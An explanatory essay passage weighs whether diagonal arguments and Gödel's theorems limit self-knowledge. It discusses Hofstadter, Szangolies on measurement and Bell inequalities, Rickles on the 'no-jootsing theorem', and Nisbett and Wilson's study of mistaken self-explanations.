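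A diagonal argument about a person would need a question that any answer they give makes that answer false. "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" is one, if they must say yes or no. "Am I jealous of my brother?" isn't, because answering it need not change whether the person is jealous. Gödel's theorems would apply only if a person's beliefs formed a theory that met the theorems' conditions. Hofstadter's comparison is a suggestive analogy, but it doesn't show that beliefs meet those conditions.

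In physics, Szangolies (2020) tries to supply the details. He applies the pattern shared by the diagonal arguments to measurements, and finds a limit on how much anyone can know about a system. He uses this limit to derive violations of Bell's inequalities, which are characteristic of quantum mechanics. Other researchers can check whether measurements satisfy his assumptions, but they couldn't test a general remark about self-knowledge in this way.

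Hofstadter also thought that an endless ability to jump out of any system of rules might be unique to human consciousness. Rickles (2025), in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*, argues that this ability has a hard limit, which may reveal something about consciousness. Turing's series of theories gives one precise version of such jumps, and a program can carry out the finite ones. Rickles describes the limit as a generic result for theories that aim to cover everything, including observers. Such a general result would presumably hold for unconscious observers too, so it couldn't by itself explain what is special about conscious ones.

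Many failures of self-knowledge have more ordinary causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people said they preferred one product because of its quality. The products were identical, and the choice apparently depended on where each was placed. This mistake doesn't follow from any diagonal argument, and a person who learns about the experiment can correct their explanation.
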